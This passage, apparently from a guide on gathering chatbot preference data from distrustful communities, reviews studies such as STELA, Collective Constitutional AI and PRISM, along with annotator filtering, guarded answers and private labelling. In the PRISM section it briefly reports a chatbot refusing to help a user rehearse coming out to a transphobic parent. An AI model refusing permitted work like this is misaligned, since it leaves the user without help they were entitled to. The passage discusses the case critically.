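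That is reassuring about payments for preference data, where the work is physically harmless. But patients can ask a doctor about side effects, while annotators often can't find out how a company will use their answers in three years. Someone short of money may sign anyway, and the higher participation rate will look like trust. The $500 offer in Chicago may have worked this way, compensating people for their worries without removing them.

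Paying little or nothing would not solve this, since it asks people to subsidise a wealthy company. A fair arrangement pays a good hourly rate that the developer publishes in advance, and it covers the time people spend hearing about the project even if they decline. People who stop partway should be paid for the part they did. Recruiters should earn a wage, not a commission, so that they lose nothing when someone says no.

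Generous payment attracts people who don't qualify. The Oakland recruiters had instructions not to argue with anyone who insisted on taking the survey and getting the free haircut, and 14 of the people who came to the clinic were outside the study's target group. Checking eligibility for a preference project is more delicate, because demanding proof that someone is queer or Navajo is insulting and can be dangerous. A partner organisation that already knows its members can vouch for them without passing on their names.

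### What to record at each step

In the invented example, the developer invited 2,000 adults and 360 finished. The other 1,640 dropped out at three different points.

| Step | People lost | What it could mean | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2,000 invited to 1,200 reached | 800 | Wrong contact details, unread messages, or people avoiding a caller they don't want to hear from | Every attempt, with its date and method, and whether the message came back |
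| From 1,200 reached to 480 agreeing | 720 | Distrust, low pay, no time, no interest in chatbots, or advice from a community body to refuse | Who asked, what terms and payment they offered, and a reason if the person wants to give one |
| From 480 agreeing to 360 finishing | 120 | A tedious or upsetting task, technical trouble, or second thoughts about consent | The last comparison completed, the time spent, and any request to delete answers |

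The developer can't tell from the counts alone which problem to fix. If the other steps went as before, 450 people would finish if recruiters reached 1,500 people instead of 1,200, or if they still reached 1,200 but 50% agreed instead of 40%. Better contact details might help recruiters reach more people, while getting a larger share to agree might take a better contract.

The reasons people give for refusing to take part are useful, but politeness distorts them. In DC-HOPE, the most common reasons women gave were that they didn't need help (32%) or weren't interested (29%), and only 3% called the study intrusive. Some of those who said they weren't interested may have found it intrusive but not wanted to say so to a friendly recruiter. Saying "no time" can also be a polite way to avoid calling a study intrusive.

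A small experiment can help show why people decline. The developer gives everyone the same protections but randomly varies where the invitation describes them. For half the people its recruiters reach, the invitation opens with who holds the data, which uses the contract forbids and who can check. For the other half, the same facts appear further down, in their usual place. If more people in the first group agree to take part, worry about misuse was keeping some of them away. With 600 people in each half, the developer could expect to detect a difference of about eight percentage points. It could also randomly vary the payment, as in Chicago, to see whether people simply want more for their time.

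The developer will also need to know something about those who didn't take part, such as their age group and district, to judge later how far their absence skews the results. It should keep this information as totals, and list names only for people who have asked not to be contacted again. In a small town, a file showing who turned down the project that the council supported, or who started it and later withdrew, could cause as much trouble as the answers.

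## Choosing between group discussion, public voting and individual ratings

A developer can ask participants to discuss answers in a group, vote on proposed rules, or rate answers alone. Researchers have tried all three methods with members of the public since 2022, but they didn't recruit people for their distrust of developers. Their studies therefore provide mostly indirect evidence of how well each method suits a wary community.

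### Group discussion

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) describe a four-stage process they developed at Google DeepMind for getting chatbot rules from historically marginalised groups in the United States. They worked with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

The first stage produced chatbot conversations for participants to discuss. Four experts from fields such as journalism and civil rights law listed the themes of abusive speech about each group. The researchers then had a language model play both user and chatbot in conversations on those themes, for example one in which the chatbot hints that Latino people may be undocumented. From hundreds of conversations per theme, they picked six to ten for each session. They left out grossly offensive answers, to spare the participants, and plainly harmless ones, which would have given people little to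 discuss.

In the second stage, a vendor recruited 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They met in eight focus groups, two for each community. Each person first spent about half an hour alone, rating the appropriateness of the chatbot's answers on a seven-point scale and explaining their ratings. They then joined a 90-minute video call, where a professional moderator led a discussion of each conversation and everyone rated it again in private. The first group from each community could also name themes the experts had missed, and the researchers added these for the second group. Each person received $150.

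Participants went by two letters of their choice, and neither the moderator nor the researchers knew who they were. But they appeared on video, the researchers recorded the calls and stored them temporarily, and one researcher was always present but not visible.

In the third stage, two of the researchers turned participants' objections into rules. When one participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different groups into a final list of 38. In the fourth stage, experts checked the rules against what participants had said. The participants could have checked the rules themselves for another hour's pay, about $3,300 in total.

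Participants in the discussions gave reasons as well as rules. One chatbot answer attributed the low number of African Americans in technology to poor access to computers and the internet. A participant called it "partly correct" but said it left out that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". The developer would not have known what was missing if the participant had only given the answer a low rating.

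### Whether marginalised groups want different rules

Bergman and colleagues used ten categories to sort their rules and the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. Some rules fitted more than one category, so the 38 rules produced 47 codings. The table gives each category's share of the codings, with the number in brackets.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
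|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% (10) | 0% (0) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Helpful | 19.1% (9) | 4.9% (4) | 16.7% (4) | 6.7% (1) |
| Humble, such as admitting uncertainty | 12.8% (6) | 4.9% (4) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Harmless | 10.6% (5) | 30.5% (25) | 37.5% (9) | 73.3% (11) |
| Respecting human rights | 0% (0) | 11.0% (9) | 0% (0) | 13.3% (2) |

Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others routinely dismiss may care more about even-handed answers. They admit this is conjecture, and the table is weak evidence for it.

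The participants were reacting to conversations full of veiled stereotypes, which people would naturally call biased. They had little reason to ask for rules about weapons or threats, because the researchers had removed the worst material, whereas developers write their lists to cover everything a chatbot might do. The categories also overlap. The researchers put a STELA rule against racial and religious prejudice under "impartial", but they define the human rights category to include freedom from discrimination, which Claude's rules mention.

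There was also no comparison group, such as white men, looking at the same conversations. When Anthropic later asked roughly 1,000 Americans for rules, without focusing on marginalised groups, those Americans also put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic's own list did. The gap in the table may therefore be between developers and the public in general. A vendor recruited the participants, so people who refuse to do paid research for Google had no say in the rules.

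The specific rules are more useful than the percentages. Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. A developer could act on both immediately. Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules and leave open whether community rules reduce harm better than a developer's.

### Letting participants choose the criteria

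STELA's participants discussed conversations that someone else had picked. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried to give participants more control over what they discussed. They specified only the application, a chatbot that helps high-school students with history, and had participants work out which qualities its answers should have.

Participants first learned the method on an unrelated subject, so the examples wouldn't influence them. They then chatted with the model about any historical topic they liked, labelled its answers with the values they noticed, and grouped their labels. Finally, they met to agree on a list of criteria with definitions and examples.

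The researchers tried this with 11 American students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India, paying them $17 an hour. The students' labels for the same answer about Thanksgiving included "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often wrote "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students meant the treatment of slavery and Native Americans. A developer who only counted the word would have wrongly concluded that the groups agreed.

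The students settled on six criteria and the Indian group on eleven. This difference is weak evidence about Americans and Indians in general, because Soni and colleagues did not choose representative groups, and men were over-represented in both. The final meetings also differed, since six students met in person while 12 Indian participants met online and lost time to technical problems. Some Indian participants blamed the short discussion for the lack of consensus, and others blamed their own inflexibility.

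The method is demanding for participants. Early participants produced labels such as "introduction" and "summary" until the researchers improved the training. Soni and colleagues also warn that group discussions can reproduce society's power relations, and suggest smaller sessions for people who might be talked over. A community project could, for example, hold a separate session for younger members or for women.

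### Public voting

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, on *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The 1,002 participants were American adults selected to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, because the survey company's tools didn't cover it. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, after pilots without that filter attracted junk answers.

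Participants used Polis, an open-source voting website. Each person saw statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add a statement for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

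Polis groups people by how they vote. The software places each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

If group 1 contains 90% of the voters, a statement that 95% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 agree with has 87.5% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list. The lowest score they included was 0.723, which a statement would get if about 85% of each group agreed with it.

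They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas matched Anthropic's existing ones. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The score is meant to prevent that, and it does protect any large group that votes differently from the rest, but not a community too small to form a cluster. Imagine groups of 600 and 400, with 20 Navajo voters in the larger one. All 20 reject a statement, while 95% of the other 580 and 90% of the smaller group accept it. Agreement in the larger group is still 92%, so the score is 0.83 and the statement passes. Those 20 people also couldn't pass a rule that only they care about. Huang and colleagues didn't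 break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their analysis can't show whether a minority objected to any of the rules.

To test the rules, researchers trained two versions of a Claude model that differed only in whether they used the public's rules or Anthropic's. The public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two versions did about equally well in tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version more often declined to give political opinions.

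That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model followed any particular rule. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate it. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, point out that Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle, on disability rights, in its later models. They see this as the limit of consultation, since the participants had no power over the final model.

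### Voting within a community

A community can avoid being outvoted by holding its own vote. CIP's *Community Models* describes offering such votes to several groups, using Polis and the same scoring. CIP used an existing model instead of training a new one for each group. The model drafts an answer, checks it against the group's rules and revises it before the user sees it. This is much cheaper than training, and a group could change its rules without retraining a model.

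One group, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass conversations on to parole agents, so the group had good reason to be careful about whom they confided in. Under their rules, the model should put legal advice ahead of contact with a parole officer. A developer's experts might easily have recommended the opposite. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain AI policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples, and Nigerian influencers wanted one that would suggest local solutions first.

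All three groups finished their rules, but many of the people who wrote them hardly used the resulting chatbots. CIP gives no usage figures, but says this happened because people could get what they wanted by asking an ordinary chatbot, and because groups agreed on abstract values such as "be fair" more easily than on what they needed. CIP now suggests starting with questions that existing models get wrong, and using community rules where people can't adjust the system themselves, such as in a hospital or a court.

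Low use of a separate chatbot doesn't mean its rules were bad. A developer could build the same rules into a chatbot that people already use. But a community deciding whether to spend several evenings on a rule set should first ask where its members would encounter the result.

### Individual ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection of individual ratings. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific in late 2023. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

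Participants first described themselves and their values, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. They then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued the conversation with the favourite, and then explained the choice.

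The 21 models are now obsolete, so PRISM's rankings of them are only of historical interest, but some of its other findings still matter. Even the best single model for Americans was the favourite at most 45% of the time when people compared it with three others. The qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that people's rules will predict their ratings, or the reverse.

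Later researchers have learned most from what the participants wrote. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the 1,500 descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value in more than 23%. But some people who wanted truth meant cited sources, some expert consensus, and others unpopular views they thought models were suppressing. Participants disagreed more openly about whether AI should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't.

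A choice between two answers also can't express the conditions many participants wrote, such as "unless I ask for it". One person complained that a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A rule against hostile language about trans people would probably have wide support, but a model that applied it without exception would fail this user. Comparing answers to ordinary questions would never reveal the problem.

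The percentages are rough. People wrote about 40 words each and may have left out things they took for granted. Two human coders who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Comparing the methods

| | STELA | CALMA | Collective Constitutional AI | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 44 | 26 | 1,002 | 1,500 |
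| **What it yields** | 38 rules, with reasons | Two lists of criteria, with examples | A rule set covering 95 ideas | 68,371 scored answers |
| **Who sets the agenda** | Experts and researchers choose the conversations | Researchers choose the use, participants the criteria | Participants add statements, researchers remove some | Participants choose topics, researchers the models |
| **Effort for each person** | About two hours | Several sessions | A few dozen votes | About 70 minutes |
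| **Who could recognise a participant** | Anyone on the call | Anyone in the discussion | Few people, since the votes carry only a random ID | Possibly anyone who reads the published conversations |

Only PRISM's method produces data that can train a reward model directly. It is also cheap per item. Its participants earned about £15,750 in total, or 23p for each scored answer. STELA's participants earned $6,600 for 38 rules, and the researchers also had to pay experts and a moderator. But if a model follows the rules, a few of them can influence far more of its answers than a few scores can.

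Which method best protects privacy depends on whom the participants fear. On a video call, replacing a name with two letters won't stop a neighbour from recognising someone, so a text chat would be safer for queer people in a small town. Individual ratings avoid exposing participants to neighbours but give the developer far more information about them. PRISM uses a code to link every conversation to a detailed personal profile. Its terms forbid users of the dataset from identifying participants, but Kirk and colleagues accept that risks remain. Voting reveals the least, though a participant's own statement could identify them if it describes an unusual experience.

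Group discussion lets people question the developer and hear one another's doubts before they give it anything, which should matter a great deal to those who distrust it. Voting and rating don't allow this unless the developer adds a meeting beforehand. The community should choose the discussion's moderator, and it might well refuse to let an unseen researcher listen.

All of these methods collect views on how the model should behave, but people who distrust a developer may care more about how the developer behaves. The Second Life Project's members worried about where their conversations would end up, which rules about the model's answers can't settle. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't do it. That was reasonable for a list of training rules, but the same test could remove a demand such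 as "Don't give our chats to the police". A developer should keep demands about its own conduct on a separate list and answer each one in writing.

### Using the methods in sequence

The methods miss different things, which is the main argument for combining them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, with the principles people wrote for PRISM. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the principles, and safety in 2.5% and 10.7%. People who rate everyday answers rarely see a dangerous or discriminatory one, so they have little reason to mention safety or fairness. Some of the difference must also come from the questions, since PRISM asked for principles directly.

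Bell and colleagues used a language model to draft ten rules, half from the annotators' reasons and half from the PRISM principles. They compared these with ten rules inferred only from which answers annotators chose. Of 51 people who saw both sets, 40 preferred the combined one for governing AI in the United States. When other participants rated the rules one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either set. People apparently judge a rule set as a whole, so a community should see the complete list before approving it. Bell and colleagues also say their rules are only candidates that the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

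A developer could start with a few discussions about answers that existing models get wrong, as CIP recommends. For the grandmother's cough remedy, people might say that the chatbot should ask which plant she uses. Individual ratings would then show whether they still prefer that answer when it is longer, or when the question is urgent. The developer would draft rules from the discussions and ratings, and the community would vote to accept, change or reject them.

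There is some evidence that people accept a process with more than one step. In *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a language model interviews people about their values, and participants then judge which values are wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports a trial of this method with 500 Americans on divisive questions such as advice about abortion, in which 89% considered the result fair, even if their own value didn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly. But people who distrust AI companies may not want to confide in a chatbot about abortion, and a general sample of Americans doesn't show how they would react.

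Part of the case against a sequence is that each round takes more of people's time, creates more records for someone to leak, and loses participants. In the invented project, 360 of the 480 people who agreed to take part finished, or 75%. If the same share stayed for each of two further rounds, only about 200 would remain, and they might be the most patient or the most trusting. New people could join at each stage, but they would be voting on an agenda that others had set.

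More stages also give the developer more chances to change the meaning of what people said. Somebody has to turn the discussion into test questions and the ratings into rules. Small changes of wording can add up, and a participant who no longer recognises the result may conclude that the developer decided everything in advance. None of these studies compared a full sequence with a single method in the same community, so they don't show whether the extra work produces a better model.

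For most wary communities, a short sequence of discussion, ratings and a vote is worth trying, because the final vote lets people reject the developer's interpretation of what they said. The developer can limit the burden by keeping the discussions small, inviting different people to do the ratings, and putting only one page of rules to the vote. If people will agree to only one session, the developer should use it for discussion if it doesn't yet know what is wrong with its model, and for ratings if the community has already told it.

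## Writing comparison tasks and recognising unreliable answers

People comparing answers can choose only from those they are shown. If both answers to a question about a grandmother's cough tell her to see a doctor, nobody can record a preference for an answer that asks which plant she uses for it. The choices will still look like ordinary data, and the developer may conclude that the community wants what everyone else wants.

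### Answers that people never see

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper on Meta's Community Alignment dataset, measured how narrow models' answers are. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to reflect different values, and the fourth was the ordinary output of Meta's Llama 3.3.

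Most of the answers varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score on each scale. They then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to score their answers.

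In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model on each scale. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition or security than any model did. They didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis left out every time someone picked Llama's ordinary answer, so it may understate how many people were content with it.

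Developers usually produce answers for comparison by running a model several times with some randomness. On average, only 15% of the sets of four made this way included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When researchers instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values", those shares rose to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set.

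The change also affected what a model could learn. In one test, an AI judge always chose the more traditional answer, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on those choices. With ordinary sampling, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in 49% of comparisons with its original version, no better than chance. With the new sampling, it did so in 81%. The test shows that a model can learn such preferences from varied answers, but because an AI judge stood in for people, it doesn't show whether anyone would like the result.

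Meta used this sampling to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. A wary community could use the same method, but the annotators' answers are poor evidence of its views. They came from a data-labelling platform in the same five countries, and needed some English because the instructions were in English. The researchers also left politics, physical health (which would include the grandmother's cough), hate speech and civil rights out of the requests they wrote, though annotators could write their own.

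Asking for "diverse values" also relies on what the model treats as diverse. It might write a religious answer and a secular one but leave out any question about the plant. The Meta study's pilot, which had about 200 participants per country, let those who liked none of the answers describe a better one. A developer should offer the same option in every comparison and pay community members to write some of the answers before the task begins.

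### Preferences that depend on the situation

Even a good set of answer options cannot capture conditions such as "unless I ask for it", which some PRISM participants wrote. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a chatbot should use African American English. For each of seven situations, participants could choose that dialect, mainstream American English, automatic adjustment to the user, an option to switch, or no preference. Most favoured either mainstream English or the option to switch. They particularly wanted mainstream English in emails, and were more open to African American English in casual settings.

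If a developer had shown these people two versions of an email, one in each dialect, most would have chosen the one in mainstream English, and the developer might have trained its model to use mainstream English everywhere. The comparison would have given them no way to say that they wanted to be able to switch between the two. The participants came from Prolific, so their views may not be typical.

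A comparison task should let people say "it depends", "both are bad" or "I don't know", and give them space to explain. A standard reward model can't learn much from "it depends", but the developer can turn the explanation into a written rule.

### Whether a choice is a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues based their warning about unsettled preferences partly on cases where one person rated the same or reworded text very differently. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting from the chatbot, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, someone rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

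The researchers sorted 44 such reversals in PRISM by likely cause. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. The 25 included all 18 reversals about greetings, thanks and similar small talk. The sorting relied on the researchers' own judgement, but developers can reasonably leave small talk out of paid tasks.

Their finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flipped without the most inconsistent annotators also came from PluriHarms, which groups requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers calculated:

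inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) ÷ (variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings)

They then simulated panels of five annotators. Their appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Neither count is 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so that figure may be the two counts added together. If so, removing inconsistent annotators flipped about 11% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer that kept only their ratings would probably train a stricter model, though the researchers leave open whether it would be a better one.

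This measure could remove sincere answers from a small community, because it counts a sharp distinction within a theme as inconsistency. For example, on the theme of tobacco, a participant whose people use it in ceremonies might rate a question about offering it to an elder at 0 and one about selling cigarettes to children at 95. Someone who knows nothing of the ceremonies might rate both at 60. The measure would treat the first participant as less consistent, even though they have the clearer view.

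Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, gender, age and sexuality predicted very little of the inconsistency in people's answers, which is reassuring about broad groups. But the analysis covered only 97 annotators, far too few to show how the filter would treat a community the size of the Havasupai.

### Removing bad data without removing dissent

Some participants click at random to get paid, and developers have to deal with them. Common filters flag people who disagree with the rest. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of these filters on two datasets with known spammers: 19 of 123 annotators in a study of chatbot safety, and 40 of 207 in a survey of online workers. The filters often removed honest people with unusual views. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, and in the survey no filter classified people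 more accurately than keeping everyone would have.

The filters assume that spammers answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A spammer who always clicks the most popular option can therefore pass a filter that removes a thoughtful dissenter. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, describes this kind of filtering as a second point at which marginalised people's views can disappear.

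Community Alignment's attention tests avoid that danger. In one, someone asks for a school science essay and only one of the answers is an essay, while the others include a recipe and a joke, so the right choice doesn't depend on the annotator's culture. But the researchers also had auditors grade annotators' written explanations, and removed people whose explanations were repeatedly poor. Because annotators had to write in English, this check might penalise weak English as well as carelessness.

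Other signs of bad data need a closer look before the developer deletes anything.

| What the developer sees | A sincere explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that often differ from the majority's | The community sees the subject differently | Show the same comparisons to other members |
| Very different ratings for similar questions | The person draws a distinction that others miss | Ask what separates the questions |
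| The same option every time | Every alternative has the same fault | Swap the order and add an answer that is plainly bad |
| A different choice when a comparison comes up again | The person has no strong preference | Offer "no preference" and see whether they use it |
| Steady choices that make no sense to the developer | The person understands "helpful" differently | Interview a few participants about what they thought the task meant |

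Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They say it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's reliability. Someone who makes 60 comparisons in an hour would see only three to five, so a short project can use repeats to find badly written questions but not to decide whom to remove.

A developer may also be able to learn why annotators disagree without asking them more questions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had a language model compile 483 concepts, such as ammunition, from an existing safety dataset. For each annotator, they then fitted a simple model that predicts an "unsafe" rating from the concepts in a text. Comparing these models can suggest whether an annotator misunderstood the task, read a vague instruction differently, or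 holds different values.

The models predicted AI annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy and revealed differences between demographic groups in human ratings. But a list drawn from a general safety dataset could easily omit what matters to a particular community, such as whether a story may be told outside a ceremony. Community members should add to the list before anyone uses it to explain their choices.

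If the developer still wants to exclude someone's answers, it should compare the results with and without them. If the result of any comparison changes, it should show that comparison to people from the same community before deciding whether to exclude the answers.

### Guarded answers

A guarded answer is one that a person withholds or alters for fear of how someone will use it. Repeating the question won't expose it, because a careful person can give the same safe answer twice. Most evidence on guarded answers comes from survey interviews, so it applies to preference data only by analogy.

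In Detroit in 1968, Howard Schuman and Jean Converse found that Black residents expressed less hostility towards white people when the interviewer was white. The interviewer's race had much less effect on their answers about living conditions. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* describes a similar finding from African countries, where people are more likely to voice prejudice against other ethnic groups to an interviewer from their own group.

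Matching interviewers to participants doesn't guarantee honesty. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study from Zambia, describes the theory that people are more comfortable and honest with someone like themselves. But people also adjust their answers to win approval, and they may care most about the approval of their own community. A queer woman might speak more freely to a stranger than to a recruiter from her mother's church, so it is safer to let participants choose their interviewers.

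The institution asking the questions can also affect the answers. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* notes that an interviewer's ties to a government agency may affect whether people admit to using drugs. In *Measuring trust in medical research*, a Black participant objected to the phrase "your ethnic group" in a questionnaire, which from a white interviewer would have made them wonder, "Are you just giving this to me because I'm Black?" A developer could easily put the same phrase on a consent screen.

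A gap between a community's answers and everyone else's may partly reflect differences in interview quality. Perales, Baffour and Mitrou (2015), in *Ethnic Differences in the Quality of the Interview Process*, found that approximate measures of interview quality differed between Indigenous and other Australians.

Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan's 2007 review of research on sensitive questions found that people report more embarrassing behaviour when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. Promising confidentiality is a less reliable way to encourage candour. Eleanor Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz found in 1992 that elaborate assurances could make people less willing to take part, perhaps by suggesting that there was something to fear.

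Comparison tasks usually have no interviewer, but participants know that a company will see their choices, and some may pick what they think it wants. *Social desirability bias in qualitative health research* calls this a demand effect when people do it to please an interviewer. Community Alignment's instructions told annotators to ignore what the company might value. That could help annotators who are trying to be good employees, but it doesn't protect those who fear the company.

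The developer can check for guarded answers by randomly splitting participants between two real ways of submitting their choices. Half send them to the developer, and half send them to a community organisation that passes on only totals. If the two halves differ on religion or the police but agree on recipes, people are probably guarding their answers, and the developer should rely on the organisation's totals for religion and the police.

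### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask a sensitive question without learning for certain any one person's true answer. A community organisation could use a later variant to estimate how many participants changed a choice because of who might see it. Each participant privately tosses a coin twice. If both tosses come up heads, they say yes whatever the truth. Otherwise they answer truthfully.

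Each person therefore answers truthfully with probability 0.75 and otherwise says yes. Suppose 70% say yes. Then:

share saying yes = 0.25 + 0.75 × true share

true share = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 60%

Nobody can be sure that a particular "yes" is true, but it is still informative, because out of every 100 people, 70 say "yes" and for 60 of them it is true. A "no" is always true, so this version protects people only when "yes" is the risky answer.

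The coin makes the estimate less precise. With n participants, the estimate's variance is 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ (0.75² × n), or about 0.373/n. Direct questioning would give 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ n, or 0.24/n, if everyone answered honestly. The ratio is about 1.56, so the organisation would need roughly 560 people to match the precision of 360 honest answers to a direct question.

The method fails if people don't trust the randomising device. If an app tosses the coin, for example, the developer could secretly record the result. A suspicious person may then say no even when the toss requires a yes. Suppose a fifth of participants always say no, and their true answers are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. The share saying yes falls from 70% to 56%, and the estimate drops to 41%. If the same fifth had said no to a direct question, the result would have been 48%. Randomised response does worse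 because the formula still subtracts all the forced yeses, including those that people refused to give.

Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues concluded in a 2005 review that randomised response was, on average, more accurate than direct questioning. But in 2018 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues, the method sometimes gave lower estimates than direct questioning, and even negative ones. Participants worried that others would take an innocent "yes" as an admission. People in a wary community should use their own coins and practise on a harmless question first. If they still find the method suspicious, the organisation should drop it.

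### Private preference labels

A similar method can hide which of two answers someone chose. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard, limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from a published result or a trained model. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a version in which the learner receives only a randomised choice:

P(recorded choice is the real one) = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

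TheParameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. At ε = 1.1, the system records the person's real choice about 75% of the time and the opposite choice about 25% of the time. Either record could be false, so neither proves what the person chose. The coin method above doesn't meet this standard, because a "no" reveals the person's true answer.

Flipping choices in both directions reduces precision more. If 60% of people really prefer answer B, an estimate from labels flipped 25% of the time has about 4.1 times the variance of one from the real choices. Precision falls further when the system has to protect everything a person contributes. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that if someone makes m choices, each one gets only ε/m. For 60 comparisons and a total ε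 of 1.1, the system would record the real choice just 50.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding noise during training instead, after averaging each person's influence, which preserves more of the signal. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also randomises training, but adds noise only where a choice affects it. The method was tested on models with up to 32 billion parameters and outperformed earlier private methods. But in both approaches, whoever runs the training needs the real choices. Participants are protected from outsiders who study the finished model, which does little to reassure someone who distrusts the developer.

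Both teams also assume that only the choice is secret, because the questions and answers are public or machine-written. That is reasonable for comparing summaries of public posts, but not when participants write their own questions. The question about the grandmother reveals a family's illness whichever answer the person picks. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the question and both answers as potentially sensitive, as well as the choice.

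With a few hundred participants, heavy noise could hide the differences the project is meant to find. It would usually be better for a community organisation to hold the records and train a reward model itself, and to use randomised response only for one or two questions that people won't answer otherwise.

### Offensive material and skipping

People who compare answers about their own community may have to read insults about it. STELA removed grossly offensive answers for this reason, but a developer that removes too much learns nothing about the insults its model produces. Developers can limit the harm by testing the worst answers with automated tools first and asking people only about those that need a community's judgement. They should never make reviewing these answers the only paid work on offer.

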